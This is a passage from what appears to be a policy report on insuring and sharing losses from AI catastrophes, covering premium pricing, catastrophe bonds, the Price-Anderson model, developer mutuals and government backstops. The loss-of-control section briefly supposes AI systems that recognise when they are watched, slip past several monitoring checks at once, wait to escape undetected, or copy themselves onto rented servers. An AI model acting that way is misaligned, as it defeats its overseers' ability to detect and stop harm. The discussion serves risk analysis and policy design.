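| Legal permissibility | Copyright and liability law are unsettled | Unclear whether a developer owes anything for a criminal's act |

Catastrophe cover is harder to price than ordinary AI cover in one respect, because catastrophes are rare. Insurers will eventually see enough chatbot errors to know what they cost, but they would have to price engineered pandemics without a comparable record of losses. They may find it easier to learn about the risks, since an insurer could station engineers at each of five developers but not at 10,000 small businesses. A mandate on every leading developer would also keep the safest ones from opting out.

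A legal cap on liability would limit the largest loss an insurer could face. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes one for developers of frontier models, together with compulsory insurance and liability without proof of fault. Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap. He also doubts that raising it far above about $200 billion would make developers more careful, and expects that they would scale back their work instead. Victims would need another source of compensation for losses above the cap.

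### What $10 billion of cover would cost

Insurers divide large covers into *layers*, each of which pays the part of a loss between two amounts. Suppose a layer pays the part between $1 billion and $11 billion, and any catastrophe that reaches it uses up the whole $10 billion. Some experts put the yearly chance of such a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, and others at 1 in 50.

The expected loss is then between $10 million and $200 million a year. But the insurer also has to be able to pay the full $10 billion. If investors set that money aside and want a return of 8% a year, it costs $800 million a year, whichever experts are right.

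| Yearly chance | Expected loss | Return on capital | Premium before expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $10 million | $800 million | $810 million |
| 1 in 200 | $50 million | $800 million | $850 million |
| 1 in 50 | $200 million | $800 million | $1 billion |

The most pessimistic estimate of the probability is 20 times the most optimistic, but the resulting premium is only 23% higher. So an insurer can quote a sensible price without settling the argument about probability, and nobody can learn much about its estimate from that price. An insurer that quotes $900 million may believe the chance is 1% and want an 8% return on its capital, or it may believe the chance is 0.1% and want 8.9%.

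This depends on the insurer holding the capital in full. A large insurer can use the same money to back hurricane, earthquake and AI policies, because those disasters rarely strike in the same year. If the AI layer required only $3 billion of extra capital, the return on it would cost $240 million. The premium would be $250 million at the optimistic end and $440 million at the pessimistic end, so the estimate of the probability would matter much more. But an AI catastrophe could make share prices fall. Trout and colleagues point out that even insurers with no direct exposure to AI would then lose money on their investments, so insurers can't share capital between AI and other risks as freely as they do between hurricanes and earthquakes.

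The leading developers could probably afford even the higher premiums. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If revenue was no lower in the second half, $1 billion would be about 3% of the year's total. The capital is harder to find. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers, according to CSIS. OpenAI's reported $300 million of cover is 3% of this layer.

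### Estimating the chance without a record

Past losses are nearly useless for pricing an AI catastrophe. ChatGPT has been public for four years without a catastrophe of this size, but four such years would be 99.6% likely if the yearly chance were 1 in 1,000 and still 92% likely if it were 1 in 50. Even 50 years without a catastrophe would happen more than a third of the time at 1 in 50, and today's models will no longer be in use by then.

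Nuclear insurers have also had few accidents from which to estimate risk. Trout's 2024 paper describes how they use causal models, which break a disaster into the steps that would have to happen, and send specialised engineers to inspect the plants. He expects insurers of AI catastrophes to do the same. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the yearly chance that someone uses an AI model to attack a power grid and causes enough damage to use up the $10 billion layer. The figures below are invented.

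| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A capable group tries within the year | 20% |
| It gets past the developer's safeguards | 10% |
| It then gets past the grid operator's defences | 10% |
| The damage uses up the layer | 25% |
| All four | 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000 |

A causal model lets the insurer check some of the steps separately. Testers can try to get past the developer's safeguards, and engineers can work out how long the power would be off. But errors in the steps multiply. If each of the four figures should be twice as high, the answer is 1 in 125, sixteen times the original estimate.

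The steps may also be connected. An attacker who can defeat the developer's safeguards is probably better than average at breaking into power companies. If such an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past the grid operator, the overall chance rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 400. Reactor components can also fail together, but an attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses in the remaining safeguards.

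Where the insurer can't test a step, it has to ask experts, and the chance that a group tries at all is mostly a matter of judgment. Competition makes this riskier. Suppose five insurers make honest estimates of the yearly chance of using up the layer, ranging from 0.1% to 2%, and the true figure is 1%. The insurer that estimates 0.1% will offer the lowest premium and win the customer, but it will have priced for an expected loss of $10 million a year when the true figure is $100 million. Trout notes that insurers charge extra when they are uncertain, and thinks they probably do so to protect themselves against this problem, known as the *winner's curse*.

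That extra charge is sensible, but it is another reason a high premium doesn't prove that the risk is high. An insurer may charge $900 million because it found the developer careless or because it hasn't studied the developer. Schwarcz and Wolff are more sceptical than Trout about how well insurers can assess and control AI risk.

### Asking insurers about imaginary disasters

The US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks as part of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, under which the Treasury collects data from insurers. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) argues that the government should run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Trout and colleagues also recommend using the programme to model AI catastrophes.

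Suppose the Treasury asks insurers what they would owe if an AI-assisted attack cut off power to several states for a week and caused $40 billion of losses. One insurer finds that it would owe $3 billion. A second has excluded AI and would owe nothing. A third can't tell, because its policies don't mention AI and its lawyers disagree. If all the insurers together expect to pay $6 billion, the government learns that the other $34 billion would fall on businesses, households and taxpayers.

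A scenario exercise is useful even if people disagree about how likely the scenario is. An insurer might discover that 2,000 of its customers depend on the same model, or that it has been covering AI losses without charging for them. The exercise would also cost less than waiting for claims. The Geneva Association similarly urges insurers to start with scenarios and pilot products rather than wait for perfect data.

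But to set a premium, an insurer needs to know how likely a disaster is as well as what it would cost. If the insured loss is $6 billion, the expected loss is $30 million a year at an annual probability of 1 in 200 and $3 million at 1 in 2,000, and the scenario doesn't help insurers choose between those probabilities. The loss estimates could also be poor while insurers don't know which AI models their customers run, whereas they can look up which buildings they cover near a hypothetical bomb.

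The Treasury should ask for the total loss as well as the insured loss. If it asked only what insurers would owe, the answer would shrink every time an insurer added an exclusion, even though the disaster would be just as bad.

### Catastrophe bonds

Developers could also raise the money from investors. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes *catastrophe bonds* for AI, modelled on those that already cover natural disasters.

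A developer would set up a separate legal entity, which would sell investors, say, $500 million of bonds and put the proceeds into safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly *coupon*, which works like an insurance premium. If no catastrophe happened before the bonds matured, the investors would get their $500 million back. If one did, the entity would use some or all of the money to pay for the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Victims' compensation wouldn't depend on an insurer's solvency, because the entity would hold the money from the start.

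Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year on average, and would want four to six times that amount on top for taking such an uncertain risk:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

The lower figure matches the 1-in-50 row of the earlier table, where the expected loss is 2% of the capital and the return is 8%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of bonds, at most 5% of the $10 billion layer. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. That seems optimistic without a law requiring developers to issue the bonds, since catastrophe bonds make up only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover, according to Trout and colleagues.

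The contract must also define the *trigger*, the catastrophic event that makes it pay. If the trigger is a court award of damages, the payout will match what the developer owes, but victims may wait years. If the trigger is something measurable, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, the payout can be quick, but the contract would pay nothing for a disaster that harmed thousands of people without crossing that threshold. The trigger could also be AI losses across the industry exceeding a set total. This avoids arguments about which company was at fault, but a careful developer's bonds could then pay out because of a careless rival. Reti and Weil suggest setting the money aside when a measurable trigger occurs and releasing it once a court confirms liability.

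They also claim the bonds would help people discover the risk. If the bonds didn't sell at plausible prices, they argue, a catastrophe may be more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. Trout and colleagues reply that somebody would still have to pay for a costly risk assessment before issuing a bond, and that developers know far more about that risk than anyone else. An investor who suspects a developer of hiding bad test results will demand a higher coupon or stay away, even if the results are in fact good.

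An outsider could infer little about the expected loss from what a catastrophe bond pays. Reti and Weil report that investors in past catastrophe bonds have wanted the expected loss plus roughly two to five times that amount, so a bond paying 12% implies an expected loss of anywhere from 2% to 4% a year. The expected loss would be harder to infer from AI bonds than from most, because a catastrophe would probably also bring down AI companies' shares. Investors who already own a lot of technology shares may refuse to buy the bonds because they don't want to lose money on both at once. Reti and Weil note that some could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

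Comparisons between developers would be more informative. If two bonds had the same trigger and length, and investors demanded 10% from one developer and 14% from the other, the investors' general nervousness about AI would affect both rates and wouldn't explain the gap. But Reti and Weil would also add a surcharge to each coupon, set by an independent index of the developer's safety practices. Any part of the gap that came from the surcharge would reflect the opinion of whoever compiled the index, not the investors'. It may still be useful, as long as nobody treats it as independent confirmation of the index.

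### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed a prospectus for its share offering on 26 October 2026. In it, the company says that advanced AI developed or used without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, and in EconoTimes). The prospectus's discussion of these risks also covers hostile use, weapons, and systems that replicate or operate autonomously.

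*Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". In EconoTimes' paraphrase, the company adds that one insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Capacity here means having the capital, and expertise means being able to estimate the risk.

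Anthropic said in its prospectus that the potential risks may be bigger than the insurance industry, but some coverage dropped the "may". *Anthropic's IPO warning on AI catastrophe risk is "a signal"* (Sellers, 2026) summarises the prospectus as saying that the risks are bigger. The article's title quotes the reaction of the cyber chief at the insurer Liberty.

The warning is weak evidence about how likely a catastrophe is. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly so that investors can't later sue them for keeping quiet, which encourages lawyers to include remote possibilities. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic instead plays down the danger and mentions existential risk only briefly. The warning is better evidence about the insurance market, because Anthropic buys insurance and presumably knows what cover is available.

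Anthropic may have more capital to cover a $10 billion loss than its insurers would put up. Mowshowitz reports that the company had $131 billion on hand. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so victims can't assume the money will still be there after a disaster.

### Misuse, infrastructure failure and loss of control

Different kinds of AI catastrophe are hard to insure for different reasons. Misuse most resembles terrorism, which insurers do cover, but its likelihood can change within months. Trout and colleagues describe how Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and carry out cyberattacks from start to finish. Anthropic first gave the model to operators of critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used it to release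 423 security fixes that month, compared with 258 in all of 2025. An insurer that set a one-year premium in January would not have accounted for the model's ability to carry out attacks or its use in fixing flaws.

Courts also might not hold a developer liable for an attack that somebody else carried out. If they would do so in only one case in ten, a 1 in 50 chance of disaster leads to the same expected claims as a 1 in 500 chance with certain liability. A low premium could therefore reflect a good legal defence rather than a safe model.

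Losses from the worst misuse of AI would far exceed what any policy could cover. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion. If someone used AI to start a pandemic that bad, a $10 billion layer of insurance would pay for about a thousandth of the losses. At an 8% annual cost of capital, holding $10 trillion to cover them in full would cost $800 billion a year.

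Infrastructure failures, whether from an attack or an accident, look the most insurable. Engineers know which hospitals and factories depend on which power lines, and an outage eventually ends. Insurers could describe several possible outages, estimate the cost of each and sell cover up to a limit. But liability insurance would pay for only part of the economic damage. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, according to Trout and colleagues. Lives accounted for $14 billion and property for $42 billion, and much of the rest came from frightened consumers changing their behaviour. Courts often refuse damages to businesses that have only lost customers, so a developer's insurer might never have to pay for such losses.

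Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators didn't intend and they can no longer stop it. Insurers have no catastrophe of this kind to learn from, and the causal model works badly because the system may try to defeat each safeguard. Suppose a developer has three checks, and each misses one dangerous action in ten. If the misses are independent, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through. But a system that has learned to recognise when it is being watched may get past all three checks in the same way, and the figure could then be close to one in ten. The earlier evidence on models that recognise tests suggests that a clean test result wouldn't show which figure is right.

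An insurer could still cover smaller incidents. If an agent copied itself onto rented servers and damaged other companies' data before anyone shut it down, the developer might owe $200 million, and a policy with that limit could cover it. The premium would be mostly guesswork, but the limit would cap the insurer's loss at an amount it could survive, while a similar mistake on a policy without a limit would bankrupt it.

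### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Some experts warn that loss of control over AI could end in human extinction. Insurance couldn't compensate for that, even with more capital or better estimates, because no claimants, courts or insurers would be left.

In purely financial terms, the fair premium for the risk of human extinction is zero, because insurers would not expect to pay any claims for it. Suppose two developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a $10 billion loss, and one of them also has a 1% chance of causing human extinction. Their insurers expect to pay the same claims, so both developers pay the same premium. Even a mandate that made developers pay for every insurable loss would therefore not charge them for extinction, the worst possible loss.

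Lawmakers could try to address this risk by imposing liability for near misses. Trout would make developers liable for incidents that easily could have caused catastrophic losses, as well as those that did. Trout and colleagues report that Weil would go further and increase punitive damages after a near miss to reflect the disaster that could have happened. If an escaped system did $1 million of damage but might have killed millions of people, the court would award far more than $1 million. Insurers would then have a reason to charge more for systems likely to escape. But some American states forbid insurance for punitive damages, so the law might have to change first.

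Reti and Weil similarly expect bonds with safety-linked coupons to make extinction less likely, even though the bonds could never pay out for it. That would work if the precautions that prevent an AI escape causing $200 million in damage also prevent one causing extinction. Secure computers and careful monitoring might well help with both. But a developer could become very good at catching clumsy escapes, and so pay a lower premium every year, while remaining just as exposed to a system clever enough to wait until it could escape undetected.

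## Who would pay for losses too large for private insurers?

An industry or a government can sometimes pay for a loss that is too large for private insurers. If an AI system caused $60 billion of damage, its developer's insurers might pay the first few hundred million dollars. The developer would have to pay the rest until its money ran out, and the victims would bear what remained unless the law made somebody else pay. Most proposals for sharing such a loss borrow from the American law on nuclear accidents.

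### How the Price-Anderson Act works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 to help start a private nuclear industry. The Act makes a reactor's owner liable, up to a ceiling, for all damages that courts award to the public after a nuclear accident. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also give up most of its legal defences, as the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains. All other American property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family whose house is contaminated can't claim on its home insurance and depends on the Act for compensation.

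The money comes in layers, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of July 2025. The first layer is the $500 million of private liability insurance that each reactor site must carry. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells this insurance, says the $500 million is a lifetime total for the site. A site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million for this coverage in 2025.

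If the damages exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. The owners pay these *retrospective premiums* only after an accident. If a court finds that the damages may exceed both layers, each owner owes up to 5% more. Beyond that, Congress decides whether to provide more money, and the Act doesn't say where it would come from.

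A $60 billion accident at one reactor would pass through the layers like this:

| Layer | Calculation | Pays | Still unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | One site | $0.5 billion | $59.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 × $158 million | $15.0 billion | $44.5 billion |
| Surcharge of 5% | 95 × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion | $43.7 billion |
| Congress | Its own decision | Unknown | Up to $43.7 billion |

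If Congress added nothing, the victims would be paid for about 27% of their losses, and they would wait years for most of the money. Each owner pays at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so the second layer raises only about $2.3 billion a year. Unless someone advanced the money, the victims would have been paid for less than 5% of their losses by the end of the first year.

The ceiling also depends on how many reactors fail. At Fukushima in 2011, three reactors released radiation at once, and the damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the ceiling for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, because the second layer would apply three times. An AI version of the Act would have to specify whether one faulty model's failures at 10,000 companies count as one incident or 10,000.

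The second layer is cheap because reactor owners only promise to pay if there is an accident. The $10 billion of cover in the previous section cost over $800 million a year, nearly all of it a return for investors whose money was held in reserve. Reactor owners have $15 billion of cover without setting that money aside, but their promises are worth something only if the companies can still pay after the accident.

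The Act also charges the careless owner very little extra. If a company's only reactor caused the $60 billion accident, the company would owe about $166 million towards the damage, which is less than 0.3% of the total and the same as every other single-reactor company would owe. It would also lose the reactor, which is a strong reason to be careful. An AI developer might lose less, since it could withdraw the faulty model and sell another.

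No accident has ever cost enough to draw on the second layer. The largest test of the scheme was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost the insurers about $71 million. They quickly advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they didn't spend, which some did. Trout and colleagues add that the scheme has made the government a modest profit, but one would expect that when nobody has yet called on the guarantee. Critics call the ceiling an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry the cost of the worst accidents.

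### Four versions for AI

Trout's 2024 proposal follows the nuclear model most closely. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which a law could define by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure or threat, or what the system damaged. Liability would also be *exclusive*, so victims could sue only the developer. Deployers and cloud companies would then not need cover for the same disaster, and insurers could put all their capacity behind the developer's policy.

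Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay on their own. If a developer has $20 billion, a $50 billion cap doesn't make it any less careful, because it could never have paid more than $20 billion. Compulsory insurance for the full $50 billion would make the developer pay, through premiums, for the risk of the other $30 billion too, if insurers could supply that much cover.

Under exclusive liability, a deployer who recklessly switched off every safeguard would owe the victims nothing. The law could reduce this problem by letting the developer recover money from the deployer afterwards. Trout and colleagues note that laws of this kind usually allow this.

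In a companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), Trout proposes that the government cover losses above the cap. Governments tend to rescue people after a disaster whether or not they promised to, so Trout would have the government charge each developer a fee in advance, based on how risky that developer is. The fees would fund industry research to reduce the uninsurable risks.

He suggests dividing the money through *quadratic financing*, a way of matching private contributions that favours projects with many backers. A project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. A project that gets $4 million from one developer would receive $4 million in total, while one that gets $1 million from each of four developers would receive $16 million, provided the fund is large enough. Research that helps only one company would therefore attract little extra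 money, although companies could cheat by agreeing to back one another's projects.

The fee would be much harder to set than a private premium, which mostly pays for capital. A government would not need that capital and could charge only the expected loss, so the fee would depend entirely on the estimated probability of a payout. For $100 billion of cover, the fee would be $10 million a year if the annual chance of a full payout is 1 in 10,000, and $200 million if it is 1 in 500. The paper's case depends on accurate pricing, which nobody can currently provide.

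*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes three tiers: compulsory private insurance for developers of frontier models, a pool run by the industry, and federal reinsurance for the rarest and largest losses. Unlike the nuclear second layer, the pool would cover recurring losses that are not catastrophic. That seems a poor use of the pool, because private insurers handle recurring losses best. If the pool covered only those losses, the government would also have to step in at a much lower level of loss than it does for reactors.

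Trout and colleagues (2026) sketch a scheme with more layers of cover. Conventional insurers would bear some of the loss, but Trout and colleagues don't expect them to supply most of the money. They add a mutual owned by the developers, catastrophe bonds of the kind described earlier, and a government backstop at the top. They also want the government to get something in return, such as security requirements, disclosure or a premium.

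CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages, after regulators have collected data on AI incidents and worked out which losses insurers won't cover. Federal money would cover only losses beyond what the industry's own funds could pay, so that developers and insurers still had a financial reason to prevent them. CSIS credits Trout and colleagues with a layered scheme for AI that has about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But Trout and colleagues give $500 million and $13 billion as figures for nuclear power, and they call the proportions of the layers in their AI scheme illustrative.

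| Scheme | Pays first | Pays next | Pays last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson | Private insurance | All reactor owners, after the accident | Congress, if it chooses |
| Trout (2024) | Compulsory insurance, up to the cap | No separate layer | Government, for a fee based on risk |
| Stetler | Compulsory insurance | Industry pool, for recurring losses | Federal reinsurance |
| Trout and colleagues (2026) | Conventional insurance | Mutual and catastrophe bonds | Government, with conditions |
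| CSIS | Private cover | Industry-funded pool | Federal backstop, once data exist |

CSIS also wants the law to define in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the loss must be, and who certifies it. As a warning, it cites the drug company Merck, which fought its insurers over about $1.4 billion of losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. The insurers said their exclusion for acts of war applied. The parties settled in January 2024, a day before New Jersey's highest court was to hear the case.

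CSIS reports that Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two specialists in insurance law, expect worries about insuring AI to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", because existing policies pay some AI claims and a specialist market will develop. CSIS answers that if they are right, its backstop would never pay out and would cost nothing. This is true of the payouts, but a promise to cover losses can change behaviour before anyone collects on it, and American terrorism insurance suggests how.

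### What terrorism insurance restored, and what it cost

Insurers covered terrorism without charging much for it until the attacks of September 2001, after which they excluded it. Many bank loans required terrorism cover that borrowers could no longer buy, and Trout and colleagues describe how this grounded airliners and stopped large construction projects. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by promising that the government would share very large losses. Britain had done something similar in 1993, after the Provisional IRA's bombing campaign drove reinsurers out of the market.

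The American programme, as Carpenter describes it, requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses. After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and the government pays most of the rest if losses exceed a threshold. If the total insured loss stays below a level set by law, the Treasury must recover much or all of what it paid through surcharges on later commercial insurance premiums.

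Government cover can create moral hazard, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an insurer owes $6 billion after a disaster. It pays the first $1 billion and 20% of the rest, or $2 billion in total, and the government pays the other $4 billion. If the disaster has a 1% yearly chance, the insurer's expected loss is $20 million a year, instead of $60 million without the government's share. Suppose a customer could halve that chance with a $20 million precaution. This would reduce society's expected loss by $30 million a year but the insurer's by only $10 million, so the insurer couldn't offer a discount large enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the customer.

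The later surcharges don't fix this, because every business pays them whether or not it was careful. A yearly government fee of $40 million would fix it if the fee fell to $20 million for a customer that took the precaution. Trout and colleagues call the terrorism programme a straight subsidy, cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, and prefer the nuclear scheme, in which the industry pays before the government does.

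A free backstop would probably do more harm in AI than in terrorism, because AI developers have more control over the risk. They decide what to train, how thoroughly to test it and when to release it. The owner of an office tower can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack.

The existing programme would help little after an AI disaster. CSIS says the programme covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, which could include an attack that used AI. An accidental model failure would not qualify. The government also shares only the losses that insurers owe, so it would pay nothing where policies exclude AI.

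Leung and colleagues think a backstop like this has the most capacity to cover extreme losses but the weakest political prospects, because no large AI loss has yet forced governments to act. It took such a loss to bring about the terrorism programme, and by then the market had already frozen. Waiting lets legislators see which losses insurers refuse to cover, but it leaves the victims of the first disaster without a backstop.

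### An insurer owned by the developers

A mutual would let the leading developers insure one another. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) argues that somebody has to be responsible for managing frontier AI's risks, and that the courts can't do it. Courts are slow, and most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers, without experts finding out what went wrong. A mutual would enforce safety standards on its members, have them review one another's incidents, and pool their spending on safety research.

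Dattani and Kvist have a commercial interest in this because they co-founded AIUC, which develops standards, audits and risk models, all of which a mutual would need. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, their earlier article, discloses that they co-founded the company.

Nuclear power again provides the precedent. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by electricity companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects reactors and shares good practices. If a company ignores its warnings, the institute can take them to the company's board and to the federal regulator. A mutual owned by AI developers could similarly make inspection a condition of cover, and members would have a reason to insist on it because they would help pay for one another's disasters.

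NEIL pays for damage to its members' own plants, including the cost of cleaning up a site after an accident, while a separate pool of commercial insurers covers harm to the public. An AI mutual would instead cover what its members owe to outsiders. The loss of a reactor has a fairly clear maximum, but these liabilities do not, so the mutual's policies would need limits.

Rivalry is a bigger obstacle, because an engineer from one AI company who investigated an incident at another could learn how the other company trains its models. The mutual could employ its own inspectors and give members only the inspectors' conclusions, but then members would have to trust a report they couldn't check. Competition authorities might also object if rivals agreed on which models were safe to release, since the companies could use such an agreement to delay products or keep newcomers out.

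Who controls the mutual's standards matters for the same reason. If votes were proportional to premiums, the largest developer could write rules that suited its own methods. If each member had one vote, several careless companies could outvote a careful one. Directors from outside the industry could instead hold the deciding votes, and a government that backed the mutual could require this.

The developer whose membership matters most may also decline to join a voluntary mutual. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that coordinates risk management. The article proposes giving such a body legal powers, compulsory membership and government oversight, as the United States does for the organisation through which stockbrokers regulate themselves. Developers could not then stay out of the mutual, but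 expelling a reckless developer would mean shutting it down.

### Making rivals pay for a bankrupt developer

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the law would require all the other frontier developers to cover the rest. American states use a similar arrangement when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

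The table shows a $60 billion loss caused by a small developer, E, which can pay $1 billion. All the figures are invented.

| Developer | Could pay | Share of the other $59 billion, split equally | Share by computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $400 billion | $14.75 billion | $29.5 billion |
| B | $100 billion | $14.75 billion | $17.7 billion |
| C | $30 billion | $14.75 billion | $8.85 billion |
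| D | $10 billion | $14.75 billion, which bankrupts it | $2.95 billion |

Equal shares work for reactors because most reactors are large and a company with ten of them pays ten shares. Among AI companies as unequal as these, equal shares could bankrupt D for a loss E caused. Splitting the loss by computing power avoids that in this example. It also makes A's share $29.5 billion, which gives A a reason to worry about a company it might otherwise ignore.

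That worry is the main attraction of the scheme. Friedman expects developers to respond with safety agreements, shared tools for controlling AI systems, and outside audits. He suggests that the law exempt such agreements from competition rules to remove any doubt. He also expects developers to form mutuals, perhaps offering more cover to members that take more precautions. But unlike the members of a mutual, A would have no right to inspect E or refuse to insure it. A might also use safety as an excuse to impose terms that E couldn't afford.

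Another weakness of the formula is that computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its care. If A doubled its spending on safety, its share of the cost of E's disaster would stay the same. A regulator could add test results or audit findings to the formula, but would then face the difficulties with testing described earlier.

To limit moral hazard, Friedman would prefer to make the developer at fault spend everything it can before the other developers pay. He admits that this could destroy a company that was close to an important safety discovery, or hand its staff and models to a less careful one. The law could instead make the other developers pay for losses above a fixed sum and treat their money as a loan. Either way, they owe nothing unless a court finds the first developer liable.

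### Open models, foreign victims and a loss nobody can pay

Some developers publish a model's *weights*, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. An insurer can't see who uses such a model, and the developer can't withdraw it. Exclusive liability would make the developer liable for harm caused by a stranger who removed the safeguards two years later. A mutual would probably refuse to insure a developer on those terms, and if the law required cover, that refusal would effectively ban publishing the weights of powerful models. Under shared residual liability, other companies would have to pay for harm from a model that none of them could fix.

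Yearly policies suit these models badly, because a policy can lapse while copies of the model are still in use. The nuclear scheme deals with a similar problem, and one of the 95 reactors in its pool, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, still takes part although it no longer operates. A law could likewise make developers keep contributing for models they have published or retired, or pay several years' contributions at release. Either requirement would be hard to enforce against a developer that had closed or was in a country without the rule.

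Compensation for victims abroad is an even larger gap. Radiation from a nuclear accident is worst near the plant, but a faulty AI model can fail in fifty countries on the same day. If $40 billion of a $60 billion loss fell outside the United States, a federal backstop might cover only the domestic losses, and Congress might not vote to compensate foreigners. Foreign victims would then depend on the private layers of insurance and compete with American victims for that money.

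A treaty exists for nuclear accidents, but it provides little money. Each member country sets up its own compensation scheme, and the others add to it after a large accident. For an accident in the United States, their contributions would currently total about $57 million, or about a tenth of one percent of $60 billion. AI has no such treaty, and none of the four proposals above would create one.

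However developers share losses, a large enough loss would exceed what they could pay together. With the invented companies in the table, a $600 billion disaster caused by A would use up A's $400 billion. The other four have $141 billion between them, so all five would go bankrupt and $59 billion would remain unpaid. The shortfall would be much larger if most of that wealth were shares in AI companies, as seems likely, because those shares would collapse in value after such a disaster. A government might also halt AI services while it investigated, cutting off the income the companies had promised to pay from.

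A mutual can partly protect itself by collecting money in advance and keeping it in government bonds, but this ties up capital. Only a government can pay for losses beyond what the mutual can cover. The government should decide beforehand who gets paid first, because early claimants could otherwise take all the money. The Price-Anderson Act requires a federal court to approve a plan that sets priorities before payments exceed 15% of the available funds.

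### Which layers should rise with autonomy?

The first layer, the deployer's private cover, is the easiest to link to autonomy. The amount can depend on what the agent is allowed to do and how quickly someone catches its errors, as in the schedule for the payment agent.

Contributions to an industry pool could also rise with autonomy. Suppose a pool needs $500 million a year from two developers whose models do equal amounts of work, and counts each unsupervised task as five supervised ones. If the first developer's customers leave 20% of tasks unsupervised and the second's leave 80%, the first pays $150 million and the second pays $350 million. The pool could use planted errors to check how well customers supervise their agents.

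The size of the upper layers should not depend on the stage of autonomy. A chatbot that only answers questions belongs in the lowest stage, but if it helped somebody make a biological weapon, the loss could exhaust every layer. The charge for covering disasters of that kind should depend on what the model can do.

Nuclear law has a comparable arrangement for reactors below 100 megawatts, which stay out of the second layer. Their owners need between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, depending on the reactor's capacity and how many people live nearby. The government pays any damages above that, up to a total of $560 million. Company size would be a poor guide to how much an AI developer should contribute to the upper layers, because a small company can own a dangerous model, whereas a small reactor can do less damage than a large one. Test results would be a better guide. Trout and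 colleagues suggest that governments share summary scores from classified tests of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Each developer's contribution could depend on those scores.

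## Would compulsory insurance make AI companies more careful?

The layers of cover described in the previous section could pay every victim without making AI companies more careful. A mandate improves safety only if insurers prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, which Trout calls a *net regulatory effect*. Scholars disagree about whether insurers of AI could do this.

### What insurers can do

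Insurers can refuse to cover a company, and under a mandate, a company that no insurer accepts can't legally operate. They can also make safeguards a condition of cover. Trout's example is protection against *prompt injection*, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document take over an agent. Insurers can charge safer customers less, send inspectors, and withdraw cover from customers that become careless.

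Some insurers pay for safety research. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash and has studied headlights that don't dazzle oncoming drivers. Insurers also lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

Once an insurer has sold a policy, it has a reason to prevent accidents, because each one it prevents adds to its profit. In a voluntary market, the insurer might worry that a customer that became very safe would stop buying insurance, but a mandate removes that worry.

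But competition weakens an insurer's incentive to invest in prevention. If one insurer spends $5 million teaching a developer to contain its agents, a rival can offer that developer, now safer, a cheaper policy the next year. Trout therefore expects more prevention from one specialised insurer than from many competing ones. An insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm that its customers don't have to pay for, so Weil and Arnold want any insurance requirement to come with liability.

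### What went wrong in cyber insurance

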